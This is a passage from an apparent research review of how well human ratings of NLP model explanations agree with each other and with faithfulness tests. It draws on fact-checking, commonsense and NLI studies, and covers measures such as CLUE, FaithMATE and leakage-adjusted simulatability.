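Krippendorff advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. By that standard, the alphas are very low. Yet Wang and colleagues describe the values of W as "moderate to strong ranking agreement" and conclude that their human evaluation is reliable.

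Both sets of figures can be right because alpha compares the scores that people gave, while W compares the order in which they placed the systems, of which there were at most seven. For example, if one rater gives three systems average scores of 4.5, 4.2 and 4.0, and another gives them 3.1, 2.9 and 2.6, the raters agree on the order but not on any of the scores.

Averaging can widen the gap further. Suppose that 10% of the variance in ratings comes from differences between systems that all raters perceive, and 90% is individual noise. Alpha is then 0.10. Averaging each rater's scores for a system over 30 claims divides the noise variance by 30, from 90 parts to 3, and leaves the shared 10 parts unchanged. Two raters' averages would then correlate at 10/13, or 0.77. This is higher than the rank correlation of 0.58 for informativeness, so it is not surprising to find a low alpha together with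 a high W.

This explanation assumes that the raters' rankings come from averages over the claims. Wang and colleagues do not specify this, and they could have ranked the systems separately for each claim. Averages seem more likely, because such high rank correlations would be hard to get on single claims when the normalised alphas are only 0.23 to 0.37.

### Testing the defence of the ratings

Wang and colleagues offer several reasons not to worry about the low alphas. One is that people use rating scales differently: some are generous and others strict. They tested this by calculating a normalised alpha that adjusts for scale use. For soundness, it rose from 0.13 to 0.30, so scale use accounts for some of the disagreement. If it accounted for all of it, the normalised alpha would be close to 1. On informativeness and readability, about three quarters of the disagreement expected by chance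 remained after the adjustment. Wang and colleagues claim only that scale use explains part of the problem.

They also point out that all four values of W are statistically significant. Significance is easy to reach, because it only means that the rankings are unlikely to be random. With five raters and seven systems, a W of about 0.42 is enough. If the raters agreed on which system was worst and ordered the other six at random, W would average 0.50 and would usually be significant. If they agreed on both the best and the worst and ordered the other five at random, W would average 0.71, which is higher than three of the four reported values.

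Some systems seem to have been easy to rank. CofCED's explanations are disconnected sentences taken from news reports, and the raters put it last for soundness and readability. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score the explanations, and on the same dataset it gave CofCED 1.93 for soundness and every other system between 4.41 and 4.73. A high W could therefore come largely from agreement that CofCED was bad. It does not show that the raters agreed on the more interesting comparison, whether G-Defense was better than L-Defense. Reporting how many of the five raters preferred each would have shown whether they did.

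The presentation may also have affected the rankings. G-Defense's explanations appeared as a graph with text, so raters could have recognised them and responded to the format the same way on every claim. That would make the ranking more stable without making it a better measure of reasoning quality.

Another part of the defence is that disagreement is normal when people judge text. Wang and colleagues cite *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (2018), in which Amidei, Piwek and Willis found that annotators diverge because of "ineliminable factors" and warned that trying too hard to remove disagreement may reward text that is less like natural human language. In *Agreement is overrated*, the same researchers reviewed 135 papers from text-generation conferences, found that most of the ratings fell short of the usual standards for agreement, and argued for using correlation to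 assess reliability. By that standard, G-Defense's ratings are ordinary.

But differences in taste don't always explain poor agreement. *We need to consider disagreement in evaluation* traces disagreement to the data and the context as well as to the annotator. *RankME* (2018) increased reliability by combining continuous scales with direct comparisons between texts, which shows that reliability depends partly on study design. So the alpha of 0.10 for informativeness may partly reflect how Wang and colleagues asked the question.

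The defence supports the modest conclusion that these five people ordered the systems in roughly similar ways on these 30 claims. Its support for any conclusion about a particular explanation is much weaker. Agreement between people who rated the same claims also does not show that the order would be the same for another 30.

None of this measures whether the explanations reflect how G-Defense reached its verdicts. Wang and colleagues write that the graphs reflect "the internal reasoning process", but no rating scale covered that. The explanation looks like a chain of reasoning because it includes verdicts on the parts of a claim, but GPT-3.5 produces those verdicts after Flan-T5-large has chosen the overall one. They are therefore post hoc, although Flan-T5-large did receive the competing explanations as input.

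The misleadingness scale could penalise faithful explanations. If G-Defense wrongly labelled a true claim false, an accurate explanation of how it reached that label would not fit the true verdict, so raters would score it as misleading. This scale also has the highest alpha, probably because raters can check explanations against a known verdict.

Wang and colleagues also had the five people judge whether the claims were true, with and without explanations. They made fewer errors with explanations, and slightly fewer with G-Defense's than with L-Defense's. This is better evidence of usefulness than a rating, because the judgements can be checked for errors. But as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, better performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness.

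### When low agreement is not a defect

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) defend low agreement more directly. They studied systems that answer questions from Wikipedia articles and select sentences from those articles as the explanation. Each of 75 crowdworkers rated a single system on 25 questions, judging whether each answer was correct and rating two statements from 1 to 7. The utility statement was that the explanation helped them decide whether the answer was correct, and the consistency statement was that it helped them understand "how the model came up with its answer".

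The weighted Kappas were 0.42 for correctness, 0.30 for utility and 0.33 for consistency. Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that people would usually take such values as a sign of poor annotation, but they reply that annotation and evaluation have different aims. Annotators try to find the right label for an item, so their disagreements are errors. Schuff and colleagues wanted to know how users perceive explanations, and users do differ. They argue that researchers can still use noisy responses to compare systems if the statistics are adequate.

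This is convincing for utility, because if an explanation helps one person and not another, averaging their answers gives a fair picture of how much it helps people in general. It is less convincing for the correctness of an answer, which is a matter of fact but still had a Kappa of only 0.42. It is also a poor defence of ratings that researchers use as evidence about the model. The model reached its answer in one particular way, so if two people disagree about how it did so, at least one of them is wrong.

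*Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* reported much higher agreement between its two raters, with a Cohen's Kappa between 0.72 and 0.81 on the five datasets. The paper introduced RExC, a system that selects parts of the input, looks up related background knowledge, and then writes an explanation from which it makes its prediction.

The study's design made agreement easier. Following *e-ViL*, it asked raters a single question with four options, tested them on the task first, and showed them only cases in which the model was right, so they didn't have to decide how to rate a good argument for a wrong answer. By contrast, Schuff and colleagues' crowdworkers saw both right and wrong answers and had to judge how the explanation affected their own understanding.

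The high Kappas are still impressive given the prevalence problem. On the e-SNLI dataset, raters answered with a plain yes about 87% of the time, averaged over the systems, their variants and the human-written explanations. If the other three options count as one, chance agreement is about 77%, so a Kappa of 0.76 requires the raters to match on about 95% of the explanations. The raters evidently agreed on what it takes to justify a correct answer.

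The researchers did not treat this as evidence of faithfulness and ran separate tests for it. In one, removing the parts of the input that mattered most to the explanation made the predictions worse, and removing the parts that mattered most to the prediction made the explanation less useful for predicting the answer. Both effects were larger than when they removed parts at random. In another test, they added noise to the model's internal representation of the input, and predictions and explanations became unstable at similar noise levels. The researchers describe these tests as checking necessary conditions for faithfulness and note that nobody has found sufficient ones. The results suggest that RExC's explanations and predictions depend on similar information, which agreement between raters could not have shown.

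### Which aspects people agree on

It is hard to tell from these studies how much the aspect being rated matters, because the raters, tasks and formulas also differ. *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) offers a cleaner comparison, with ratings of 3,500 explanations for answers to commonsense questions. People wrote some of the explanations, and GPT-3.5 wrote or polished others. Five crowdworkers rated each explanation on eight aspects, giving 140,000 ratings in total. The workers came from a group of 28, hand-picked after a qualification test and trial rounds.

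Brassard and colleagues then replaced one randomly chosen rater with a language model and recalculated alpha. They also measured how closely the model's ratings followed the majority of the five people. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI.

| Aspect | Alpha, five people | Alpha, GPT-4o replacing one | Correlation of GPT-4o with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer it supports | 0.866 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
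| Contrasts the answers | 0.784 | 0.794 | 0.896 |
| Related to the question | 0.655 | 0.666 | 0.750 |
| Overall quality | 0.613 | 0.624 | 0.758 |
| New information | 0.442 | 0.485 | 0.714 |
| Unnecessary information | 0.433 | 0.416 | 0.457 |
| Factual | 0.399 | 0.441 | 0.688 |
| Well written | 0.365 | 0.409 | 0.611 |

People agreed most about which answer an explanation supports, which a reader can usually tell from the text, as with "Negative, because the customer had to wait". They agreed much less about whether the statements were true, the aspect closest to correctness, and least about whether the text was well written. That last question combined grammar, fluency and coherence in a single yes or no, so raters may have weighted them differently.

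Prevalence does not explain this pattern. The majority judged 93% of the explanations to be related to the question and 72% to be well written. The split was more lopsided for relatedness, yet alpha was much higher. For factual statements, 84% received a yes and only 4% a no, so prevalence may have lowered alpha somewhat.

Agreement ranged from 0.365 to 0.866 across the eight aspects, so a single pooled figure, like the 0.51 for ELV, is a poor guide to agreement on each scale. The same carefully selected raters judged the same kind of explanations on every aspect, so most of the difference must come from what the researchers asked.

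Agreement on an aspect is also a poor guide to its influence on people's overall opinion. Brassard and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the overall rating from the other aspects. New information accounted for 58% of the model's feature importance, factual accuracy for 20%, and support for the right answer for only 2%. People seem to have rewarded explanations that taught them something, but a fact that is new to the reader may play no part in a model's choice of answer.

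Replacing a person with GPT-4o left agreement about the same or slightly raised it on most aspects. Brassard and colleagues interpret a rise as a sign that the model leans towards the majority. Agreement alone does not show that the model is an adequate substitute for a person, because its correlation with the majority was only 0.457 for unnecessary information. Majority ratings from two people and a language model correlated at 0.83 with those of the full panel, compared with 0.89 for three people. Adding a language model to three or more people made little difference or did slight harm. The researchers advise against replacing people completely. Newer models may do better, but if they saw only the question, the answer and the explanation, they would be no better placed than people to judge faithfulness.

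Brassard and colleagues try to connect one aspect to faithfulness. They say that if an explanation supports a different answer from the one the model predicted, it does not reflect the model's reasoning. This mismatch is a reasonable warning sign, and people can detect it reliably. However, an explanation that supports the predicted answer is not necessarily faithful, because it can still give the wrong reason for that answer.

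### Reliable scores that measure something else

Low reliability limits validity. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If one rater's informativeness score for a G-Defense explanation has a reliability of 0.10, its correlation with faithfulness or any other property of the explanation can be at most 0.32. Averaging the five raters' scores raises the reliability to 5 × 0.10 / (1 + 4 × 0.10), or 0.36, and the limit to 0.60.

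The same calculation is more favourable to Zhou and colleagues. If we treat their Kappa of 0.51 as an approximation of the reliability of one student's score, the average of five students' scores has a reliability of 0.84, which limits its correlation with any other measure to 0.92. The scores failed to track faithfulness because the students saw nothing of the decision process, not because they disagreed with each other.

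Readers can also agree about which steps of a reasoning trace mattered to the model and all be wrong. Schuff and colleagues tested ten real systems and five artificial ones. One artificial system presented the correct answers from the dataset with the sentences that human annotators had marked as supporting them. Crowdworkers gave its explanations an average of 6.1 out of 7 for helping them understand how the model came up with its answer, while the ten real systems scored between 5.0 and 6.3. No model had produced the artificial system's answers, so its ratings cannot have measured how well crowdworkers understood a model's decision process.

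The crowdworkers could tell whether the sentences led to the answer. The average fell to 2.3 when the correct answers came with random sentences, and it was 2.1 when random answers came with the correct supporting sentences. When the sentences did lead to the answer, the crowdworkers apparently took this as showing how the model had found it, and one participant commented, "I see why the model thought it".

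## Explanations of fact-checking verdicts, rated by people and tested for faithfulness

Research on automated fact-checking lets us compare people's ratings of explanations with other measures of the same explanations. In 2020, researchers had people rank explanations of verdicts and try to work out the verdicts from them. In 2025, researchers evaluated a system called CLUE using both human rankings and an automatic test of faithfulness, so we can check whether people preferred the more faithful explanations.

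### Working out the verdict from the explanation

In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) trained what they describe as the first models to explain verdicts on factual claims. The claims came from PolitiFact, a US website whose journalists write a long report on each claim, give one of six verdicts from "true" to "pants-on-fire", and summarise their reasons in a short justification. The models explained each verdict by selecting four sentences from the report, which had 39 on average.

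One model, Explain-Extractive, learned only to pick sentences that resembled the journalists' justification. Explain-MT (for "multi-task") learned to pick these sentences and predict the verdict at the same time, and the two tasks shared parts of the network.

Three annotators then ranked the journalists' justification and the two models' selections for each of 40 claims, with ties allowed. The criteria were coverage of the important points, lack of redundancy, lack of contradiction, and overall quality. Agreement was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.26 for coverage, 0.18 for redundancy and 0.32 for overall quality. For contradiction it was −0.1, which is worse than chance. One annotator thought the journalists' justifications were the most contradictory of the three, while the other two ranked them best.

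In a separate task, two annotators used each explanation to decide whether the claim was true or false, or reported that the explanation did not contain enough information. They could not copy the verdict from a justification, because the dataset leaves out justification sentences that contain the verdict or similar words.

This task tests informativeness by asking annotators for a verdict, which can be wrong, whereas a high ranking for coverage only shows that an explanation seems to the annotator to contain the important points. For example, one claim was that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. Explain-Extractive's selection mostly repeated the politician Marco Rubio making the claim, so it gave readers little basis for a verdict. Explain-MT's selection included the figure of 699,924 cancelled modifications, slightly more than half. Yet Explain-Extractive's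 text was closer in wording to the journalists' justification.

The table shows the average ranks, where lower is better, and the results for true-or-false verdicts.

| | Journalists | Explain-MT | Explain-Extractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank for coverage | 1.48 | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| Average rank for overall quality | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Both readers gave the right verdict | 40.3% | 30.0% | 23.7% |
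| Both gave the wrong verdict | 6.4% | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| Both found the information insufficient | 6.5% | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| The readers disagreed | 46.8% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Fleiss' Kappa | 0.269 | 0.345 | 0.399 |

The rankings and the inferred verdicts put the three sources in the same order, which is some evidence that the annotators' judgments of coverage were valid. Kappa puts them in the opposite order, so using it to choose the best explanations would have selected the least informative ones. Atanasova and colleagues were surprised that people disagreed most about the journalists' justifications. A possible reason, judging from the table, is that readers of Explain-Extractive's selections often agreed that they couldn't tell the verdict. When two readers agreed, they had the right verdict 76% of the time with the journalists' justifications, 52% with Explain-MT and 40% with Explain-Extractive.

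Having to choose between true and false may also have divided readers of the journalists' texts, since a good justification of a "half-true" verdict gives reasons on both sides. But allowing all six verdicts did not help, as readers then disagreed about 67.5% of the journalists' justifications and agreed on the right verdict for only 20.8%.

The task measures how well an explanation conveys PolitiFact's verdict, which may differ from the model's. The jointly trained model was often wrong, with a macro-F1 of only 0.323 across the six verdicts. If the model wrongly labels a claim false and its explanation leads readers to answer "false", the explanation has conveyed the model's verdict correctly, but the task counts this as a failure. Scoring the same answers against the model's verdicts would have brought the task closer to a test of simulatability without new annotation.

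### How CLUE finds the sources of a model's uncertainty

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a method for explaining why a model is sure or unsure of its verdict. The model receives a claim and two passages of evidence, and predicts whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. One claim was that pyramids in Antarctica show that ancient civilisations lived there. Both passages attributed the pyramid-shaped mountains to glaciers, but the model was only 44% certain that the claim was false. A fact-checker cannot work out from a percentage alone what to look into next, so CLUE points to phrases that agree or conflict.

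CLUE measures uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for the three labels:

u(X) = −Σ P(y | X) log P(y | X)

Here X is the claim with its evidence, and the sum runs over the labels y. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10, which occurs when the three labels are equally likely.

CLUE finds the phrases using the model's attention heads, which determine how much each word's representation draws on other words. It takes the last-layer head that matters most to the answer and extracts its weights between words in the claim and each passage, and between words in the two passages. A clustering algorithm groups strongly linked words, and neighbouring words in a group form a phrase. This produces pairs of phrases from different texts, such as "pyramids" in the claim and "pyramidal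 peak" in a passage. GPT-4o then labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

Sun and colleagues put the three pairs with the highest weights into a prompt that asks the model for a verdict and an explanation of how the pairs affect its certainty. They call this version CLUE-Span. A steered version also changes the model's attention as it writes, which keeps the explanation closer to the chosen phrases. In the 100 attention heads with the most effect on uncertainty, it multiplies the attention weight on every word outside those phrases by 0.01 and then rescales the weights.

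The phrases in CLUE's explanations come from inside the model that makes the prediction, so the explanations are linked to the decision process in a way that ELV's were not. However, this link depends on a single attention head, and the phrases are often incomplete or vague. Sun and colleagues inspected 150 pairs and found that 35 contained such a phrase, such as "D" for "vitamin D". GPT-4o had mislabelled 21 pairs, and 13 of those appeared in the explanations.

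### Measuring faithfulness to uncertainty

To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. They made 12 such changes, one at a time, to each of 600 items per dataset, and recorded how much the entropy changed and whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. If "frozen" before "peaks" made the model much less certain, a faithful explanation should mention "frozen", but there is no reason to mention it if it made no difference.

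The score is the correlation between the change in entropy and whether the explanation mentions the word:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ is the average change in entropy when the explanation mentions the inserted word, and M₀ is the average when it does not. In addition, s is the standard deviation of the changes, and p is the share of cases where the explanation mentions the word. A positive score means the explanations tend to mention the words that matter more.

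Sun and colleagues compared CLUE with a baseline that asked the same model to find the important phrases itself. Across three models and two datasets, the average score was −0.094 for the baseline, 0.027 for CLUE-Span and 0.062 for steered CLUE.

These correlations are weak. Even at the best individual score, 0.102, mentions account for only about 1% of the variance in how much the inserted words matter. The score also depends heavily on the set-up. When the researchers added a third passage of evidence on one dataset, the baseline's score rose from −0.028 to 0.08, higher than either version of CLUE had scored there with two passages. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods on the same inputs than for judging whether an explanation is faithful in absolute terms.

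### Whether people preferred the more faithful version

Sun and colleagues recruited 12 people online to rank the three methods' explanations for 40 claims. Half the claims came from HealthVer, a dataset of health claims with scientific evidence, and half from DRUID, which contains claims from fact-checking websites. Each person ranked the explanations for ten claims on five criteria. The explanations came from Qwen2.5-14B, the model with the best faithfulness scores. The table gives its faithfulness scores and the explanations' average ranks, where a lower rank is better.

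| | Baseline | CLUE-Span | Steered CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Faithfulness, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| Rank for helpfulness | 2.025 | 1.892 | 1.867 |
| Rank for coverage | 1.967 | 1.775 | 1.758 |
| Rank for non-redundancy | 2.050 | 1.908 | 1.833 |
| Rank for consistency with the input | 1.875 | 1.783 | 1.817 |
| Rank for overall quality | 1.967 | 1.908 | 1.925 |

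CLUE-Span had the best average rank for overall quality but was not the most faithful version. It led steered CLUE by only 0.017, or two rank positions in total over 120 rankings. Steered CLUE did better on helpfulness, coverage and non-redundancy.

On HealthVer, people ranked CLUE-Span best on all five criteria, but on DRUID they ranked steered CLUE best on all five. Steered CLUE had the higher faithfulness score on both datasets. Sun suggests that steering may have helped more with DRUID's long, complex passages.

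The evidence that people preferred CLUE to the baseline is weaker than it looks. Sun and colleagues report that people ranked a CLUE explanation first 67% to 78% of the time, and the baseline first 24% to 34% of the time. But two of the three explanations came from CLUE, so random rankings would put one of them first about 67% of the time. CLUE's share for overall quality was 67.8%, almost exactly the chance rate. Its share was highest for non-redundancy, at 76.2%, so people may really have found CLUE's explanations less repetitive.

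The participants also did not agree about which explanations were helpful. Kendall's W for helpfulness was 0.003, 0.013, 0.016 and 0.079 in the four sets of claims. Three people ranking explanations of a single claim at random would have an average W of 0.33, so these figures presumably pool rankings from many claims. If each covers 30 rankings, from three people and ten claims, chance would give an average of about 0.03, and the four values average 0.028. Sun and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the complexity of the task. The rankings show little sign of a shared preference that could track faithfulness. Agreement was much higher in only two cases, 0.44 for consistency and 0.494 for coverage, both on the same set of DRUID claims.

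Sun's thesis, which reprints the study, describes a trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility. Steered CLUE stays closer to the extracted phrases, which raises its faithfulness score, but fragmentary phrases may make the text less natural. This hypothesis is reasonable, but two rank positions are very little evidence for it. The thesis also describes CLUE-Span as the more helpful version, although steered CLUE has a slightly better average rank for helpfulness. It is easier to defend Sun's more general conclusion that plausibility and faithfulness, as current tests measure it, need not improve together, so researchers should check both.

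In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had people make decisions using explanations like CLUE's. Each of 208 crowdworkers saw eight claims with a model's verdict and certainty, along with an explanation of its uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. They chose whether to use the prediction or do more research, and could click to read the evidence. According to Sun, 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants relied on the evidence more than on any other source, and they found the two kinds of explanation about equally useful. The explanations did not increase over-reliance on the model, and some people used the evidence to catch explanations that were persuasive but misleading. However, every uncertainty explanation began with a statement that it listed the parts of the evidence that most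 affected the system's certainty, and participants could not check this.

### Objections to altering the input

The automatic test of CLUE works by changing the input. In an opinion paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of this kind are unsuitable when language models explain their own outputs. They base this argument on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified as underlying such tests.

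One assumption is that models with the same predictions share the same reasoning. A language model can answer the same input differently across runs, so a single run is weak evidence. This variation matters less for CLUE's uncertainty scores, since they come directly from the model's probabilities and do not depend on which answer it outputs.

Another assumption is that a model treats similar inputs similarly if its reasoning is similar. But trivial changes, even to spacing or capitalisation, can affect a language model's answer, and adding the sentence "Please answer this question" can make it less accurate. In CLUE's test, a random adverb might change the entropy only because it makes the sentence odd. An explanation that omits such an adverb has left out a cause, but a fact-checker would hardly want a list of every quirk of wording that affects the model. The test therefore penalises omissions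 that make an explanation more useful. Still, all three methods faced this problem, so it does not easily explain why CLUE scored higher than the baseline.

The last assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. For example, a model could reject the claim about Antarctic pyramids without using either passage. Removing words from the input would then leave the answer unchanged, but they acknowledge that this result can be evidence against the explanation. If the explanation cites those words, the test has worked, because it has shown that the explanation probably does not give the real basis for the answer.

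More seriously, altered text can cause behaviour that has little to do with the original decision. A model may refuse to answer because the text has become unnatural, or it may exploit hidden patterns in text that another model wrote.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also judging explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make informed decisions and act effectively. They suggest experiments that compare people's accuracy, workload and decisions with and without explanations, much as Warren and colleagues did, but report no experiment of their own. They want actionability to complement faithfulness, because "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon."

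That seems too strong for one of their own examples, in which a model gives a doctor evidence for and against several diagnoses. The doctor can check each argument against the patient's records without knowing how the model produced it. Faithfulness matters much more to a developer looking for the cause of an error, or to a user deciding whether to trust a verdict. An explanation could therefore score well on actionability for the doctor but mislead the developer.

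### Do different faithfulness tests agree?

FaithMATE, a study in Sun's thesis, tested whether training a model to score better on one faithfulness test also improves its scores on others. If the tests only measured reactions to strange text, training on one would not be expected to improve scores on a very different one. The researchers used three language models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. They generated 40 reasoning traces for each question, scored them with one faithfulness test, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring trace to the lowest-scoring one.

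Four of the tests alter the reasoning trace by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with ellipses or paraphrasing it. Paraphrasing should not change the answer, but the other three alterations should if the model relies on the trace. A fifth test alters the model's parameters so that it "unlearns" the content of one reasoning step, and checks whether the answer changes. The sixth compares how much each word of the question contributed to the trace and to the answer.

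These tests mostly keep the question unchanged, so they are only indirectly relevant to objections to altering the input. But a trace full of ellipses is at least as unnatural as a sentence with a stray adverb, and the concern about sensitivity to wording applies to both.

Training on one of the four trace-altering tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. The tests therefore have something in common but are far from interchangeable. Training on the trace-altering tests also improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, and training on the unlearning test improved scores on the other tests in 47 of 55. These results are hard to explain if the trace-altering tests detect only reactions to odd text, because the unlearning test doesn't involve any. The unlearning test has a weakness too, because unlearning irrelevant or shuffled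 content also changed the scores substantially in research that Sun cites.

The paraphrase results are the best evidence for the objections. When the researchers trained models to score higher on the inserted-mistake test, the paraphrase score fell in 8 of 12 cases. This would happen if the models had become more sensitive to any change in wording, even a harmless one.

Combining models trained on different tests had a similar effect. One combination raised the score on the test that cuts the trace short from 0.12 to 0.38, but moved the paraphrase score from −0.022 to −0.040, further from the ideal of 0. Tests that reward a model for changing its answer may partly reward fragility.

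The objections are therefore a good reason to use several tests, including at least one in which the answer should stay the same. They do not justify abandoning such tests, since scores from very different methods partly agree. They also make CLUE's faithfulness ranking provisional, because it depends on one test with inserted words. Sun acknowledges that FaithMATE cannot show which test comes closest to true faithfulness.

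The researchers also read some of the reasoning traces from before and after training. Training on the trace-altering tests usually made the reasoning fit the answer visibly better. In one trace from before training, the model chose a spa trip as a way to improve health, but its reasoning cast doubt on that choice. After training, the reasoning supported the choice on the grounds that rest is good for health. Training on the unlearning test improved the scores on that test but changed the traces less visibly, so a person rating them could easily have missed the improvement.

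## Ratings compared with an explanation's usefulness to a classifier

Researchers can test an explanation's usefulness by giving it to a classifier and checking whether the classifier gets more labels right. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, compared this measure with human ratings of the same explanations. On one of their two datasets, the explanations that people rated higher were no more useful to the classifier. The study used GPT-2 and BERT, which are tiny by current standards, so its scores are mainly of historical interest.

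### Two generators and a separate classifier

Both generators were versions of GPT-2. The generation-only model learned only to write an explanation for an input. The joint model learned to write the explanation and predict the label, using one shared network. Neither model received the correct label before writing. A separate classifier, a version of BERT, then took the input and the explanation and predicted a label.

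The two datasets were e-SNLI, which has pairs of sentences, and ECQA, which has commonsense questions with five possible answers. For ECQA, the models saw one answer at a time, and the label was "justify" for the right answer and "refute" for a wrong one.

The first three authors rated explanations for 200 random items per dataset, answering yes or no to five questions. They first judged whether the explanation was a well-formed sentence and whether it was factually correct. Then they looked at the label and judged whether the explanation supported it. Finally, they looked at the whole input and judged whether the explanation gave a valid path of reasoning to the label and whether it added new information. The table shows the share of yes answers.

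| | ECQA, human | ECQA, generation-only | ECQA, joint | e-SNLI, human | e-SNLI, generation-only | e-SNLI, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | 60.3% | 57.3% | 60.7% | 83.3% | 86.8% | 83.0% |
| Factually correct | 59.3% | 44.3% | 33.3% | 86.0% | 75.5% | 81.3% |
| Supports the label | 68.2% | 51.3% | 32.0% | 87.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% |
| Valid reasoning | 49.0% | 28.5% | 10.7% | 77.2% | 67.0% | 68.8% |
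| New information | 17.3% | 12.6% | 21.1% | 5.2% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

On ECQA, the raters clearly preferred the generation-only model for validity and factual correctness. On e-SNLI they slightly preferred the joint model, so the evidence for the mismatch in the paper's title comes from ECQA.

Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that the joint model's wrong predictions may have affected the ratings of its explanations. The raters compared each explanation with the correct label, not the model's prediction.

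### What the classifier gained

The classifier's accuracy on ECQA depended heavily on which explanations it had seen in training:

| Explanations used in training | Tested with generation-only explanations | Tested with joint model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 25.3% | 23.1% |
| Human-written, then generated | 46.0% | 46.8% |
| Generated only | 40.6% | 46.9% |

Guessing would give 20% accuracy, and BERT reached 33.8% without explanations. With human-written explanations in both training and testing, it reached 94.5%. A classifier trained only on human-written explanations did worse with generated explanations than with none, apparently because it had learned to rely on the human-written ones. After further training on generated explanations, it did better with them than with none, and its accuracy was almost the same for both generators.

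Classifier accuracy was 2.2 points higher with the higher-rated explanations than with the lower-rated ones in the first row, but 6.3 points lower in the last. Usefulness therefore depends on the classifier's training as well as on the explanation. The large lead in ratings did not produce a large lead in accuracy in any row.

On e-SNLI, the classifier scored 86.6% with the generation-only model's explanations, 86.3% with the joint model's, and 89.8% without any. The two models' explanations differed little in ratings or in classifier accuracy, so this dataset provides little evidence about whether ratings and accuracy are related.

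That leaves a single comparison between two generators. It shows that better-rated explanations need not be more useful to a classifier, but not how often ratings and usefulness differ. Checking whether the classifier did better on the items whose explanations got high ratings would have shown more.

### Whether invented content helps

Kunz and colleagues suggest that the joint model's explanations made up for their low ratings by adding context. On ECQA, the raters found new information in them more often, but 63.7% of the explanations with new information were factually incorrect. A classifier might still get useful information from the words of a false statement, even though raters penalise it.

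Their example is a question about how an archaeologist felt on seeing artefacts he knew were fake. The proposed answer, "painful memories", was wrong. The generation-only model wrote, "Painful memories is not a feeling." The joint model wrote that people call someone a bad person for being "in fear of being embarrassed". The second explanation is off-topic, but the words "fear" and "embarrassed" might suggest better answers and so help BERT reject this one.

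This is possible, but Kunz and colleagues did not test it. The raters found new information in only about a fifth of the joint model's explanations, so the benefit would have to come from that minority. More simply, if the joint model drifted off topic more often when the answer was wrong, BERT could have learned to associate any nonsense with the label "refute". All six examples of invented content in the paper accompany wrong answers, but this is weak evidence, since four in five answers are wrong and six in a row would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

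A direct test would replace each invented sentence with one the joint model wrote for a different question with the same label. If BERT did equally well, the improvement could not come from the hints about better answers.

### Label leakage

An explanation can also help a classifier by revealing the label, which researchers call label leakage. Some ECQA explanations do this openly, such as "Car is not a correct option." In e-SNLI, the label is often clear from the wording: explanations of the form "Not all fires are large" usually go with "neutral", and explanations that someone cannot do two things at the same time usually go with "contradiction". Kunz and colleagues cite an accuracy of 96.83% for a classifier given only e-SNLI's human-written explanations and not the sentences they explain.

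An explanation that leaks the label can be useful to a classifier without being faithful. "Negative, because this is a negative review" would be very useful whenever the label was right, but it gives no reason for the prediction. Conversely, the explanation that cites "waiter" could be faithful, but a classifier that followed it would mislabel some favourable reviews.

In the study by Kunz and colleagues, the classifier, BERT, was also a different model from the joint model that wrote the explanations. BERT's accuracy therefore could not show whether the explanations described how the joint model had chosen its own labels. The explanations could not show how BERT chose its labels either, because BERT also saw the question and could ignore the explanation. Kunz and colleagues strongly advise against treating generated explanations as evidence of how a model made a prediction.

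Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had already proposed a way to control for leakage. Their measure, LAS, uses a second model as an observer that tries to predict the first model's output, right or wrong:

1. The observer sees only the explanation. If it predicts the output correctly, the explanation counts as leaking.
2. Within the leaking and non-leaking groups separately, the researchers take the observer's success with the input and explanation and subtract its success with the input alone.
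3. They average the two results, giving each group equal weight.

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's success by 10 points, while the other 10 lower it by 20. The ordinary average is a gain of 7 points, but LAS is (10 − 20) / 2, or −5.

The adjustment changed how model and human explanations compared. On commonsense questions, the observer was right 92.31% of the time with explanations from a model that had answered first, and 90.11% of the time with human-written explanations of human answers. But LAS was −1.31 for the model, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 14.73 for people. Hase and colleagues do not think leaking makes an explanation bad. They estimated that human-written explanations leak about 85% of the time in CoS-E, an earlier set of explanations for commonsense questions, and about 97% in e-SNLI.

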